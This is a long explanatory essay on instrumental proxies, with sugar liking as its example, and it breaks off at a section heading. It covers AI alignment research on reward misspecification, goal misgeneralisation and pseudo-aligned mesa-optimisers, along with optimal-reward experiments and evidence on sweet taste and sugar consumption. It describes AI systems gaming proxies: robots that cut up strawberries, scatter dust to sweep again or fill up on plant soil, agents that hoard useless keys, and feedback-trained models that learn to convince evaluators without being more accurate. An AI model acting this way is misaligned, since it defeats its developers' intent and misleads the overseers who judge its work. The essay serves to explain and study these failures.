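# Instrumental proxies that stop serving their goal, with sugar as the example

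## Means, ends and proxies

An instrumental proxy is something an agent pursues for its own sake, although selection favoured the pursuit only because it led to something else. The human taste for sugar is the standard example. On the usual account, sweet foods were a scarce source of calories for human ancestors, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Sugar is now cheap across much of the world, but people still like it, and eating as much as they want can harm them.

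AI developers face a version of the same problem. They produce most of a modern system's behaviour through training, rather than writing it by hand. The training procedure scores what the system does and adjusts the system towards behaviour that scored well. The trained system may pursue what its developers wanted, or it may pursue something that only correlated with that during training, and the developers may not notice until circumstances change. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have used the sugar example to explain this risk since at least 2007.

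Both cases start from a selection process, which keeps some strategies and discards others according to a score. In natural selection, the score is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes. In machine learning, the usual selection process is gradient descent. A program measures how well a neural network did on a batch of examples, shifts the network's numerical settings slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train systems that act, the score is a reward that depends on the results of those actions.

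The goal of a selection process is whatever it scores, or whatever its designer wants from it. The selected agent may pursue something else, or nothing at all. Selection directly produces a learned strategy, which is a way of acting that scored well. An agent can have a strategy without any picture of a goal, as a plant does when it grows towards the light.

A score can only reflect the situations that came up, which are called the training conditions. For an evolved drive, these are the ancestral environment. Distribution shift is a difference between the training conditions and the situations the agent meets later. With sugar, the goal is reproduction, the training conditions are the diets of the distant past, and the shift is the arrival of cheap sweet food. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a trait that helped in the environment where it evolved does harm in a later one.

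### Holding a strategy as a means or as an end

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it leads to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, illustrated the difference in his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket and pockets the car keys. The shopper then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza instead. Giving up the keys takes no willpower, because the shopper only wanted them as a way to get chocolate.

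The essay also gives a small piece of decision theory that shows where the two kinds of value sit. An agent assigns a utility U to each outcome O and has beliefs about how probable each outcome is, given each action A. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is a sum over all the outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

In Yudkowsky's example, an agent is deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. The agent believes that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin isn't in the utility function, so it has value only because the agent believes it makes her more likely to survive. If the agent learned that the two probabilities were reversed, it would withhold the drug, even though its goal hadn't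 changed.

Suppose instead that "sister receives penicillin" had positive value of its own in U. Learning that the drug does not work would not change that value. The agent might still withhold the drug if it also cared, and cared more, about her life. But it would then be trading one thing it wants against another, and it would keep giving useless penicillin whenever doing so did little harm to the other things it wants. An agent can drop a strategy it holds as a means when it learns that the strategy no longer works, but this news gives it no reason to drop a strategy it holds as an end.

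People who learn why they like sugar do not stop liking it. Some eat less because they also want to stay healthy, but they often find this hard, unlike putting back the car keys. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes the same point about sex in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). He knows that the sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, and that contraception now lets people have sex without reproducing. Knowing this does not turn his desire for sex into a desire to pass on as many genes as possible.

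English uses the word "want" for both means and ends, and Yudkowsky suspects that the brain does not separate them as clearly as the formula does. He describes instrumental value as a shortcut in planning. If B usually leads to C, aiming at B saves working out the whole chain each time, but the planner has to discard the shortcut where B does not lead to C. Someone who needs to get into a car does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, although that would also count as getting in. The chain can be long. In *Lost Purposes*, another of his essays from 2007, a student sits through a boring class that will never be useful because it counts towards a degree, which counts towards a further degree, which leads to a well-paid job. As long as the student remembers what the class is for, it remains a means, and the student would stop studying if offered a job that required no degree.

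While a means still serves its goal, an observer may be unable to tell whether an agent values the means for itself or only for the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health.

### A wrong score, and a wrong goal learned from a right score

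An AI system can end up pursuing something its developers did not want in two different ways, and the imaginary strawberry-picking robot in Alexander's essay can illustrate both. If the developers reward the robot for the number of pieces of strawberry in the bucket, it may learn to cut the strawberries up. This first problem is reward misspecification, a fault in the score itself. The robot earns reward for the unwanted behaviour during training, where an attentive developer could catch it.

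Now suppose the reward is sound, and the robot earns it only when strawberries land in the bucket. All the training takes place on sunny days, and the robot performs perfectly by aiming at the metal bucket's gleam. One evening a streetlight is the brightest thing in sight, and the robot throws the strawberries at it. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions, after that goal fitted the training conditions as well as the right one did. Checking the reward would not have revealed the problem, because the reward was correct every time.

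Both failures have occurred in real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment on misspecification in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Its example of misgeneralisation is a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent went to the old spot instead of the coin.

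*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a closer machine counterpart to sugar, in which an agent behaved as if a means to its goal were an end. The researchers trained the agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it saw did well. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

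"Behaved as if" is the right level of claim here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by a system's behaviour and capabilities, and does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. The definition does require competence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. The agent failed to generalise, but its behaviour gave no evidence of a goal.

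Sugar is the same kind of case as the streetlight and the keys. Nobody designed the score that natural selection applies, so it can't misstate a designer's intention, and liking sweet food presumably did help people to reproduce while the taste was evolving. Marklund and his co-authors study a different problem, despite their paper's similar title. In their case, the reward function includes something the human values only as a means, so the agent is rewarded for reaching an intermediate step. Correcting that misspecified reward would fix the problem, whereas the key-collecting agent went wrong even though its reward was correct.

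### From evolutionary psychology to alignment

The idea is older than its use in AI. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by the conditions in which they evolved. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argued that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", because natural selection cannot fit behaviour to an individual's particular situation. It can only spread traits that worked on average in the past. If human taste instead maximised fitness, according to *Adaptation executors*, a reference page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, people eating too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

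Yudkowsky wrote an essay about the phrase in November 2007, with taste buds as his main example. He distinguishes a taste bud from its cause. The cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sweet things, ate them and had children. The taste bud is a chemical sensor connected to circuits that make its owner want more of the same food, and it contains nothing about children. Eating sweet food helped those ancestors reproduce, but in a rich country today it can have the opposite effect. He writes that someone deliberately trying to maximise the spread of their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

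One reader objected that there is no real contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. On this view, organisms maximise their expected fitness as well as their limited information allows, and they do it by executing adaptations. In an unfamiliar environment, the expectations built into them are wrong. This is a fair point about why traits exist. But other readers replied that a description loose enough to cover people who deliberately have no children is compatible with any behaviour, so it does little to help predict what people will do. I think that to predict what a person will do in front of a plate of cakes, it helps to know that cake tastes good, and the evolutionary history adds very little.

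### Mesa-optimisers and the cleaning robot

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a technical vocabulary. It uses "optimiser" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimiser, but the cap itself is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

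Gradient descent is an optimiser too, since it searches through possible settings of a network. Hubinger and his co-authors call it the base optimiser, and its score the base objective. Sometimes the network that it finds may itself be an optimiser, one that plans and compares options. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word that they use as the opposite of "meta", and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is just whatever training happened to find that produced good results. With θ for the network's settings and π for its policy, the way it acts, the relation looks like this:

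θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the settings whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, while the network picks the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects which settings training picks only through the behaviour it leads to, so two networks with different mesa-objectives but the same behaviour in training get the same score.

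The vocabulary divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and reward misspecification is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. A mesa-optimiser is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data, but not robustly elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation is broader because it also covers systems that do no internal search. Hubinger and his co-authors use evolution as an illustration, with human brains as the mesa-optimisers, but caution that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

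"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two ways for a mesa-optimiser to be pseudo-aligned, illustrating each with a cleaning robot whose developers want clean floors. One robot's objective is to maximise the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. Once in use, it finds that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor, and does so to sweep again. This is called side-effect alignment because pursuing the proxy achieved the goal as a by-product in training.

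The other robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so this robot also scores well. Later it finds that soil from a potted plant fills the vacuum cleaner faster, and it stops vacuuming the floor. The robot cleaned floors as a means of getting dust, which the paper calls instrumental alignment.

The paper's term "instrumental alignment" can mislead readers who start from the sugar example. An instrumental proxy is a means to the goal, but in instrumental alignment the goal is a means to the proxy. In the paper's causal diagrams, the arrow runs from proxy to goal in side-effect alignment, and from goal to proxy in instrumental alignment. Eating sweet food helped people to survive and have children, so with sugar the arrow runs from proxy to goal, and the case is closer to side-effect alignment. For it to count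 as instrumental alignment, people would have to raise children as a way of getting sweets.

The direction of the arrow also changes how each robot fails. The vacuuming robot treats clean floors as a means, as the shopper treated the car keys, and gives them up as soon as it learns of a better way to get dust. The sweeping robot has found nothing better than sweeping, and it keeps sweeping, which earned its score in training, even after this stops leaving the floor clean.

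## Why selection builds in a taste and not the goal

People want food and sex for their own sake, even though only descendants count in natural selection. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that this is because animals don't fully understand how the world works. An animal that did would leave more descendants by caring only about descendants and choosing its food and mates accordingly. But every real animal misjudges the world, so it can leave more descendants if it also enjoys some of the steps along the way.

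If that is right, a taste for sweetness may have served the goal better than a desire for the goal itself would have, at least in the conditions in which the taste evolved. This claim is easiest to test in simulations, where a researcher can give one agent the taste and another the goal, then compare how they do.

### The optimal reward problem

Most research on reinforcement learning studies how an agent learns to earn a reward that a programmer has written. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward to give an agent when its success depends on a measure other than that reward.

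They start with an agent A that learns in a fixed way from whatever reward it has. The agent lives in an environment drawn from a distribution P, and a fitness function F scores its whole life. Each candidate reward r leads the agent to behave differently and so produces a different life history h. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the life of agent A, learning from r, in an environment drawn from P

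F is the goal, r is what the agent pursues, and P is the training conditions. The formula covers only environments in P, so a reward that is optimal under it can still be disastrous in other environments.

One candidate reward is fitness itself. For an animal whose fitness is its number of children, that would be a reward at each birth and nothing in between. Because fitness is among the candidates, the optimal reward must do at least as well as it does. Whether the optimal reward does better depends on the agent and the environments, and the researchers built two small worlds to test this. Their agents used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

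The hungry-thirsty world is a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and these locations change only between simulated lives. Eating relieves hunger for one time step. After drinking, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

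The researchers tried 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. Each reward gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many of them produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and the best one looked like this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at 0.04. With some other rewards, agents were thirsty far less often, but they valued avoiding thirst so highly that they did not eat enough.

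In the boxes world, the same grid holds two boxes in random corners. When the agent opens a closed box, it has one time step to eat the food inside before the food escapes. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. This time the researchers searched 54,000 rewards, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness during that half.

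The best reward still encouraged the agent to open boxes. A hungry agent lost 0.05 reward per step, but only 0.01 while a box was half-open. Agents with this reward spent their early life, before there was any food, opening boxes, and when food appeared they began eating at close to their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only began to learn then that boxes were worth opening. They mostly ended up waiting beside one box for it to close, while the agents that had opened boxes from the start moved back and forth between the two, which brings in more food in most of these worlds.

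An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually have learned to use water and boxes. Its estimates of future reward would have come to credit water with the meals that followed, so it would have valued water as a means. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account of this work, accept that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with a suitable learning method and a long enough life in an unchanging world, but their agents' lives were too short. With a built-in reward, each agent does not have to learn what is true in every environment, such as that food is in boxes. It only has to learn what varies, such as where the boxes are.

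Built-in rewards also last longer than learned ones. An animal can come to like a signal that predicts food, but the liking fades if food stops following the signal. Singh and colleagues point out that curiosity does not fade like this, and that children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring brings rewards. They take this as evidence that evolution built curiosity in. In the boxes world, an interest that depended on food would have faded during the foodless half of life. The built-in interest lasted until food arrived. It would also have lasted if food had never arrived, because the agent could not tell a long wait from a permanent change.

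### Agents with limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an artificial agent should have the same goals as its designer. In five experiments, they took an agent with some limitation and searched for the reward that would make it serve the designer best. They traced the advantage of rewards that differ from the designer's goal to the agent's limitations.

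One experiment varied a limit on how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, and whenever it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird can see the worm but may need to plan eight steps ahead to find a way to reach it. If it is rewarded only for eating and the worm is beyond its planning range, it has no reason to choose one direction over another. The researchers therefore let the reward include a bonus for actions the bird has not recently taken in the same spot, which makes it search systematically.

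The bonus changed nothing for a bird that did not plan at all. Nor did it help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because wanting worms was already enough for perfect behavior. The bonus helped birds between these extremes, in some cases by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

The effect was much larger when the bird could not see a worm until it was standing on it. This bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it planned from a faulty model in which worms kept turning up where it had found them before. Singh and colleagues report that, over a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm, far fewer than the roughly 60 eaten by a bird that moved at random. With the best reward, which gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, the bird ate about 409.

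The right reward did not remove the handicap entirely. Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that remembered where it had looked since its last meal and planned accordingly. The forgetful bird with the best reward ate about two thirds as many worms per step as that bird did.

In another of their worlds, a dark room lay between the bird and its food, and the bird could not tell the room's two squares apart. A bird that wanted only worms kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions had been poor. With this reward, the bird walked around the room and ate more than six times as many worms, almost as many as a bird that always took the best detour. The same reward worked nearly as well in a different world, where a giant fan blew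 the bird away from its food. A proxy can therefore keep working after some changes in its environment, and this one did because both worlds had a spot that the bird's model got wrong.

The researchers designed these worlds to expose particular handicaps, so it is hard to generalise from the size of the gains. They also tested one problem they had not designed, in which an agent learns to swing a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer's reward counted only the time taken. A reward that also depended on the height of the tip produced faster learning at every setting of the agent's learning method except the crudest.

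Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's. If so, there is less reason to give an agent a proxy as it gets better at planning and learning. But the improvement doesn't weaken a proxy the agent already has, so an animal lineage that becomes more intelligent keeps the tastes that suited its less intelligent ancestors until selection changes them.

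### How strong a taste should be

Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar conclusion by algebra, and they also derive how strong the taste should be. In their model, an agent has a chance to eat. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it passes up the food, with probability q. Eating is not always the right choice, since a jealous rival may be guarding the food. The agent gets rough signals about both probabilities and turns them into estimates by a single all-purpose rule. Let Δ be the true difference p − q, and δ the agent's estimate of it. The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it may also put a value y on eating as such. It therefore eats when

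y + δ > 0

although it would do best to eat when Δ > 0. The value of y that gives it the highest chance of success satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

This means that the taste should leave the agent undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If the agent's estimates are already right when it is undecided, the best y is zero, and the agent needs no taste for food, however much its survival depends on food. The strength of a taste reflects the mistakes it corrects, and the value of the thing itself affects that strength only through those mistakes.

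In one of their examples, the agent perceives p exactly, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Passing up food always leaves a one-in-three chance of survival, but the agent doesn't know this, and its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. When its two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. More generally, E[Δ | δ = t] = 1/6 + t/2, which is zero when t = −1/3. The best taste therefore has y = 1/3, and an agent with this taste eats unless it estimates that not eating is better by more than 1/3.

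Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for selection to supply better reckoning than a taste. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. For a brain to be born knowing what vitamin A does in the body and how that affects the chance of having children, trial and error would have to search a vastly larger space. People cannot learn such things quickly enough from their own lives either. The two economists cite a complementary argument from 2001 by another economist, Robson. An agent that cared only about descendants would have very few results from which to learn what to eat, far fewer than one that cared about getting certain nutrients.

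Their model also applies to temptation. Hunters can learn much more about how dangerous a particular hunt will be than about whether a famine is coming, because even a long run of good years is weak evidence about the next year. An agent's own beliefs should therefore have much more influence on whether it goes hunting than on whether it eats the steak in front of it. Selection can produce this pattern by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry.

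They deny that such inner conflict is an evolutionary error, or that it comes only from a mismatch between ancestral and modern conditions. If they are right, a person's struggle to resist cake is not by itself evidence of mismatch, since a forager in front of a honeycomb could have felt the same pull. Their account also suggests why people still like sugar after learning the evolutionary reason for their taste. If the taste faded whenever a person believed the food was unnecessary, it could not correct that belief when it was wrong.

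The case for proxies holds even if, as a critic might say, this work makes animals look too much like maximisers. It requires only that an agent do better with some proxy than the same agent would with the goal itself, not that animals maximise anything or that evolution reach a perfect optimum. Singh and colleagues state that they are concerned with rewards that confer an advantage, not with absolute optimality. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a bodily drive is more like a limit to stay within than a quantity to increase, because variables such as temperature and acidity have lethal limits, and that evolution often produces what is merely good enough. The hungry-thirsty agents fit part of this description, since they did best by keeping thirst in check and no more.

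### Squirrels and the concept of nutrition

In these searches, wanting the goal was always one of the options, and it lost because other rewards led to higher fitness. Natural selection has fewer options, because it can only favour variants that mutation has produced, and a desire for the goal may never have been one of them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this argument using squirrels as an example.

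Squirrels hide nuts when food is plentiful and eat them in winter. To do this as part of a plan to survive until spring and mate, a squirrel would need a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. The ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter before any such brain existed. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. A modern squirrel may not know that its hoarding leads to food later.

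According to the same argument, people like sweet food because their ancestors had to eat before they could understand why. To seek nutrition as such, an animal would need genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how a food's look and taste relate to its healthiness, and for connecting this knowledge to its preferences. To seek sugar, it needs a sensor for sugar and a connection from that sensor to its existing system of pleasure and motivation. Selection can also improve this connection in small steps, because making it slightly stronger helps straight away, whereas a concept of health does nothing for an animal's diet until it is connected to appetite.

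The supplement offers two pieces of evidence that such instincts work without understanding. A few studies have found that squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where the nuts are. This is weak support, because a squirrel that planned ahead might also bury far more than it needed, in case of theft or a hard winter. The evidence from beavers is better, because researchers separated the cue from the thing it normally indicates. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

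The taste for sweetness could have come first because it was easier to build, but that does not fully explain why it remains so strong in a species that now has a concept of nutrition. The supplement acknowledges in a note that knowledge does influence what people eat. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection might still have kept the taste because people who could reason about food could also reason badly about famine.

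### The sweet taste

A single receptor in the taste buds, made of two proteins called TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, detects sweetness. It responds to glucose, fructose and sucrose, which are major sources of quick energy, but also to many substances that are not sugars. *TAS1R2/TAS1R3 Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms Affect Sweet Taste Receptor Activation by Sweeteners* lists saccharin, sucralose and two plant proteins, thaumatin and brazzein, among these. The review *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* reports that the artificial sweeteners sucralose and aspartame attach to the same pocket of the receptor as most natural sweeteners, while brazzein attaches at a different site.

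The receptor therefore reacts to molecules that fit it and does not measure calories. In the wild, most of the common molecules that fit were sugars. Eating something that triggered the receptor helped an animal leave surviving offspring only if the molecule was a sugar, the sugar provided energy the animal lacked, and that energy made a difference to survival or reproduction. Each of these conditions held only on average.

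Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, write that the sweet taste system evolved to prioritize energy-dense food and that it engages the brain's reward pathways. They studied the receptor's structure and mention the evolutionary claim as background, without testing it. Prinz (2023), in *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, instead describes the taste as protection against poisonous plants, since a plant that tastes mainly sweet is likely to be safe. Prinz works for the German Sugar Association, which has an interest in how people think about sugar, but the safety account does not depend on his review. Sweetness could have indicated both energy and safety, and little of the evidence distinguishes between the two explanations.

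Newborn babies make a pleased face when they taste sucrose and a look of aversion at bitter or sour tastes. Since they have had almost no chance to learn what sugar does for them, this is good evidence that the liking is built in. The liking also resists change later in life. Prinz describes a trial in which people ate a low-sugar diet for three months. A pudding and a drink came to taste sweeter to them, but they preferred the same level of sweetness as a group that had not changed its diet.

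People vary in how much they like sweetness, and twin studies suggest that part of this variation is genetic. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,435 British and Finnish twins. After fasting overnight, each twin rinsed their mouth with a strong sugar solution, spat it out and rated how much they liked it. Ratings correlated more strongly between identical twins than between non-identical twins (0.50 against 0.21 in Britain, and 0.34 against 0.08 in Finland). The researchers used these differences to estimate a heritability of 48% in the British twins and 30% in the Finnish twins. Earlier studies that used sugar solutions had found between 27% and 49%.

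Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a group that is associated with genetic differences between them, not the share of the liking itself that is genetic. If everyone had inherited exactly the same love of sugar, its heritability would be zero. The twin results therefore show that people differ genetically in how much they like sweetness, but not that selection favoured the taste. Selection needs such genetic differences to tune a taste in the way that Samuelson and Swinkels describe.

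The liking for sweetness is also less universal than is usually claimed. Armitage and colleagues classed 42% of the British twins and 24% of the much younger Finnish twins as disliking sweetness, though they based this on a single solution. Liking for the solution correlated only weakly with how often people ate sweet, low-fat food (0.11 in Britain and 0.13 in Finland). Selection can act on a taste only through what the taste makes an animal eat, and in these two modern populations, at least, differences in liking accounted for little of the difference in eating.

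Most newborn mammals prefer sweetness, but several carnivores have lost the sweet taste receptor, as *Do Striped Hyenas Have a Sweet Tooth?* notes in its report of a hyena carrying off a honeycomb. This would be expected if selection maintains the taste only where it is useful. It fits the energy account and the safety account equally well, since an animal that lives on meat has little need to find sugar or to judge which plants are safe.

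### What sweetness was worth to foragers

The best measurements of what sweet food provides to foragers come from the Hadza of northern Tanzania. About 250 of the roughly 1,000 Hadza still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. *Eat first, share later* (Berbesque, Wood and colleagues, 2016) combines records made from 2001 to 2013 by researchers who walked a few metres behind men on foraging trips and noted everything they ate. The records cover 75 men and 146 person-days.

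The men ate an average of 2,405 kilocalories per trip before returning to camp, about 90% of the energy that a Hadza man uses in a day. Honey supplied 85% of the calories they ate. Intake varied widely between trips, with a median of only 910 kilocalories, and on one trip in five the man ate nothing. On trips where men found honey, they ate about 614 kilocalories of it per hour, compared with 205 for meat on trips where they got meat and 21 for berries. Berries are the other sweet food in these records, but the ones the Hadza eat are mostly seed, with a little sugary pulp.

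Honey was seasonal. When men found it late in the wet season, they typically ate about 4,700 kilocalories of it, compared with about 800 late in the dry season. A man who finds food in such bursts benefits from eating much more than he needs that day, as long as his body can store the surplus. The largest individual figure was more than 20,000 kilocalories of honey in one outing, which would be nearly eight days' worth of energy, but the individual figures are rough because the researchers judged amounts by eye, in units such as golf-ball-sized bites.

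These figures are for men away from camp, and honey is a smaller part of the whole Hadza diet. *Oral health in transition*, a study of Hadza teeth, puts honey and bee larvae at 11–15% of the calories eaten in bush camps, well behind wild plants and meat. Berbesque and colleagues warn that records made in camp miss most of what men eat on their trips, so an estimate based on those records would be too low. Even the smaller share is substantial, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans, the Honey Hunters* reports that honey can make up 80% of the calories of the Efe, foragers in the Congo.

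Hadza men and women also rank honey as their favourite food. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2014) reports this ranking and calls honey the most energy-dense food in nature. So in at least one group of living foragers, researchers have found both that people prefer the sweetest food available and that it gives them a lot of energy.

The claim that this preference led to more surviving children is an inference. Berbesque and her colleagues counted calories, but didn't compare the families of men who liked honey more with those of men who liked it less. The inference is reasonable, because people who are short of energy are worse at surviving and raising children, but it assumes that foragers who liked sweetness less would have eaten less honey and found nothing as good to replace it.

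The Hadza figures can't be applied directly to the distant past, because the Hadza are modern people who carry axes to open bees' nests. Unlike butchered bones, honey leaves no remains that could fossilise. Marlowe and colleagues argue from indirect evidence that human ancestors have eaten honey since the earliest members of the human line. Nearly all foragers in warm climates eat it, and great apes take it when they can. The researchers think those early ancestors got less honey than foragers do today, but considerably more than apes.

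Even that period is too recent to explain where the taste came from. Newborns of most mammal species share it, so it probably arose long before people used tools to raid hives, in animals for which sweetness indicated milk or ripe fruit. Honey and fruit can at most explain why selection kept the taste in the human lineage and perhaps made it stronger.

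## What happened when sugar became cheap

While sweet food was scarce, a strong taste for it could do little damage. In the usual account, sugar then became cheap and plentiful, people ate more of it because they like sweetness, and the extra sugar harmed them. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) give a recent version in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*. They describe the taste as an if-then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. They argue that companies now exploit this rule by mass-producing unhealthy food, which leads to metabolic and heart disease.

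The sugar example is offered as an illustration and is not tested. Each step in it needs its own evidence, which is much better for some steps than for others. Sugar certainly became abundant, but it is harder to show that people eat too much of it because they like sweetness. "Harm" is also ambiguous, because it can mean disease, as in medicine, or reduced reproduction, as in natural selection.

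### From luxury to staple

*Sweetness and Power* (1985), a history of sugar by the anthropologist Sidney Mintz, traces the change in England. In the first decade of the 1700s, the English consumed about 4 pounds of sugar per person per year, or 5 grams a day. A century later they consumed about 18 pounds, or 22 grams a day, and by 1900 sugar supplied nearly a fifth of the calories in their diet. Two centuries is about eight generations, which leaves natural selection little time to change the taste for sugar.

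The World Health Organization advises people to get less than 10% of their energy from free sugars, meaning added sugar and the sugar in honey, syrups and fruit juice, and suggests going below 5% for further benefit. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, these limits are 50 and 25 grams. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) notes that few populations keep to them. Britain's national diet survey found that adults under 65 got about 10% of their energy from free sugars in 2016–2019, twice the British government's limit of 5%. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of over 80 grams of added sugar a day among pregnant and breastfeeding women, three times the recommended amount.

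Consumption of sugary drinks varies widely between countries. *Burdens of type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease attributable to sugar-sweetened beverages* (Lara-Castor, O’Hearn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adults have an average of 2.6 servings a week worldwide, 17.4 in Colombia, and 0.2 in India, China and Bangladesh. Income, prices, marketing and custom must account for most of this nearly ninetyfold gap, since nothing suggests that people's liking for sweetness differs that much between countries. The taste therefore can't by itself explain how much sugar a population consumes.

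### What people did when rationing ended

Britain's rationing of sugar and sweets came close to being an experiment on whether people eat more sugar when they can get it. The government rationed sugar from 1940 and sweets from 1942. It stopped rationing sweets in April 1949, but by May some shops had sold out and closed, and the government resumed rationing them in August. *Prenatal sugar exposure shapes late-life human capital and health* (van den Berg, von Hinke and Wang, 2025) describes this episode and uses it to study health.

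Sweets came off the ration for good in February 1953 and sugar followed in September. An average adult ate 41 grams of sugar a day in the first quarter of 1953 and about 80 grams by the third quarter of 1954. People's taste for sugar can hardly have doubled in eighteen months, so the rise shows how much more they had wanted than the ration allowed. They ate most of the extra sugar on top of their existing diet. Total energy intake rose by 100 to 150 kilocalories a day, and sugar accounted for more than three quarters of that.

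This is the best evidence that people eat more sugar when they can because they want it, but it does not show that sweetness is the reason. Some other foods were rationed until 1954, so people who could not buy more meat or butter may have bought sugar for the calories. Calories are a less convincing explanation for the rush on sweet shops in 1949.

### The health of people born around 1953

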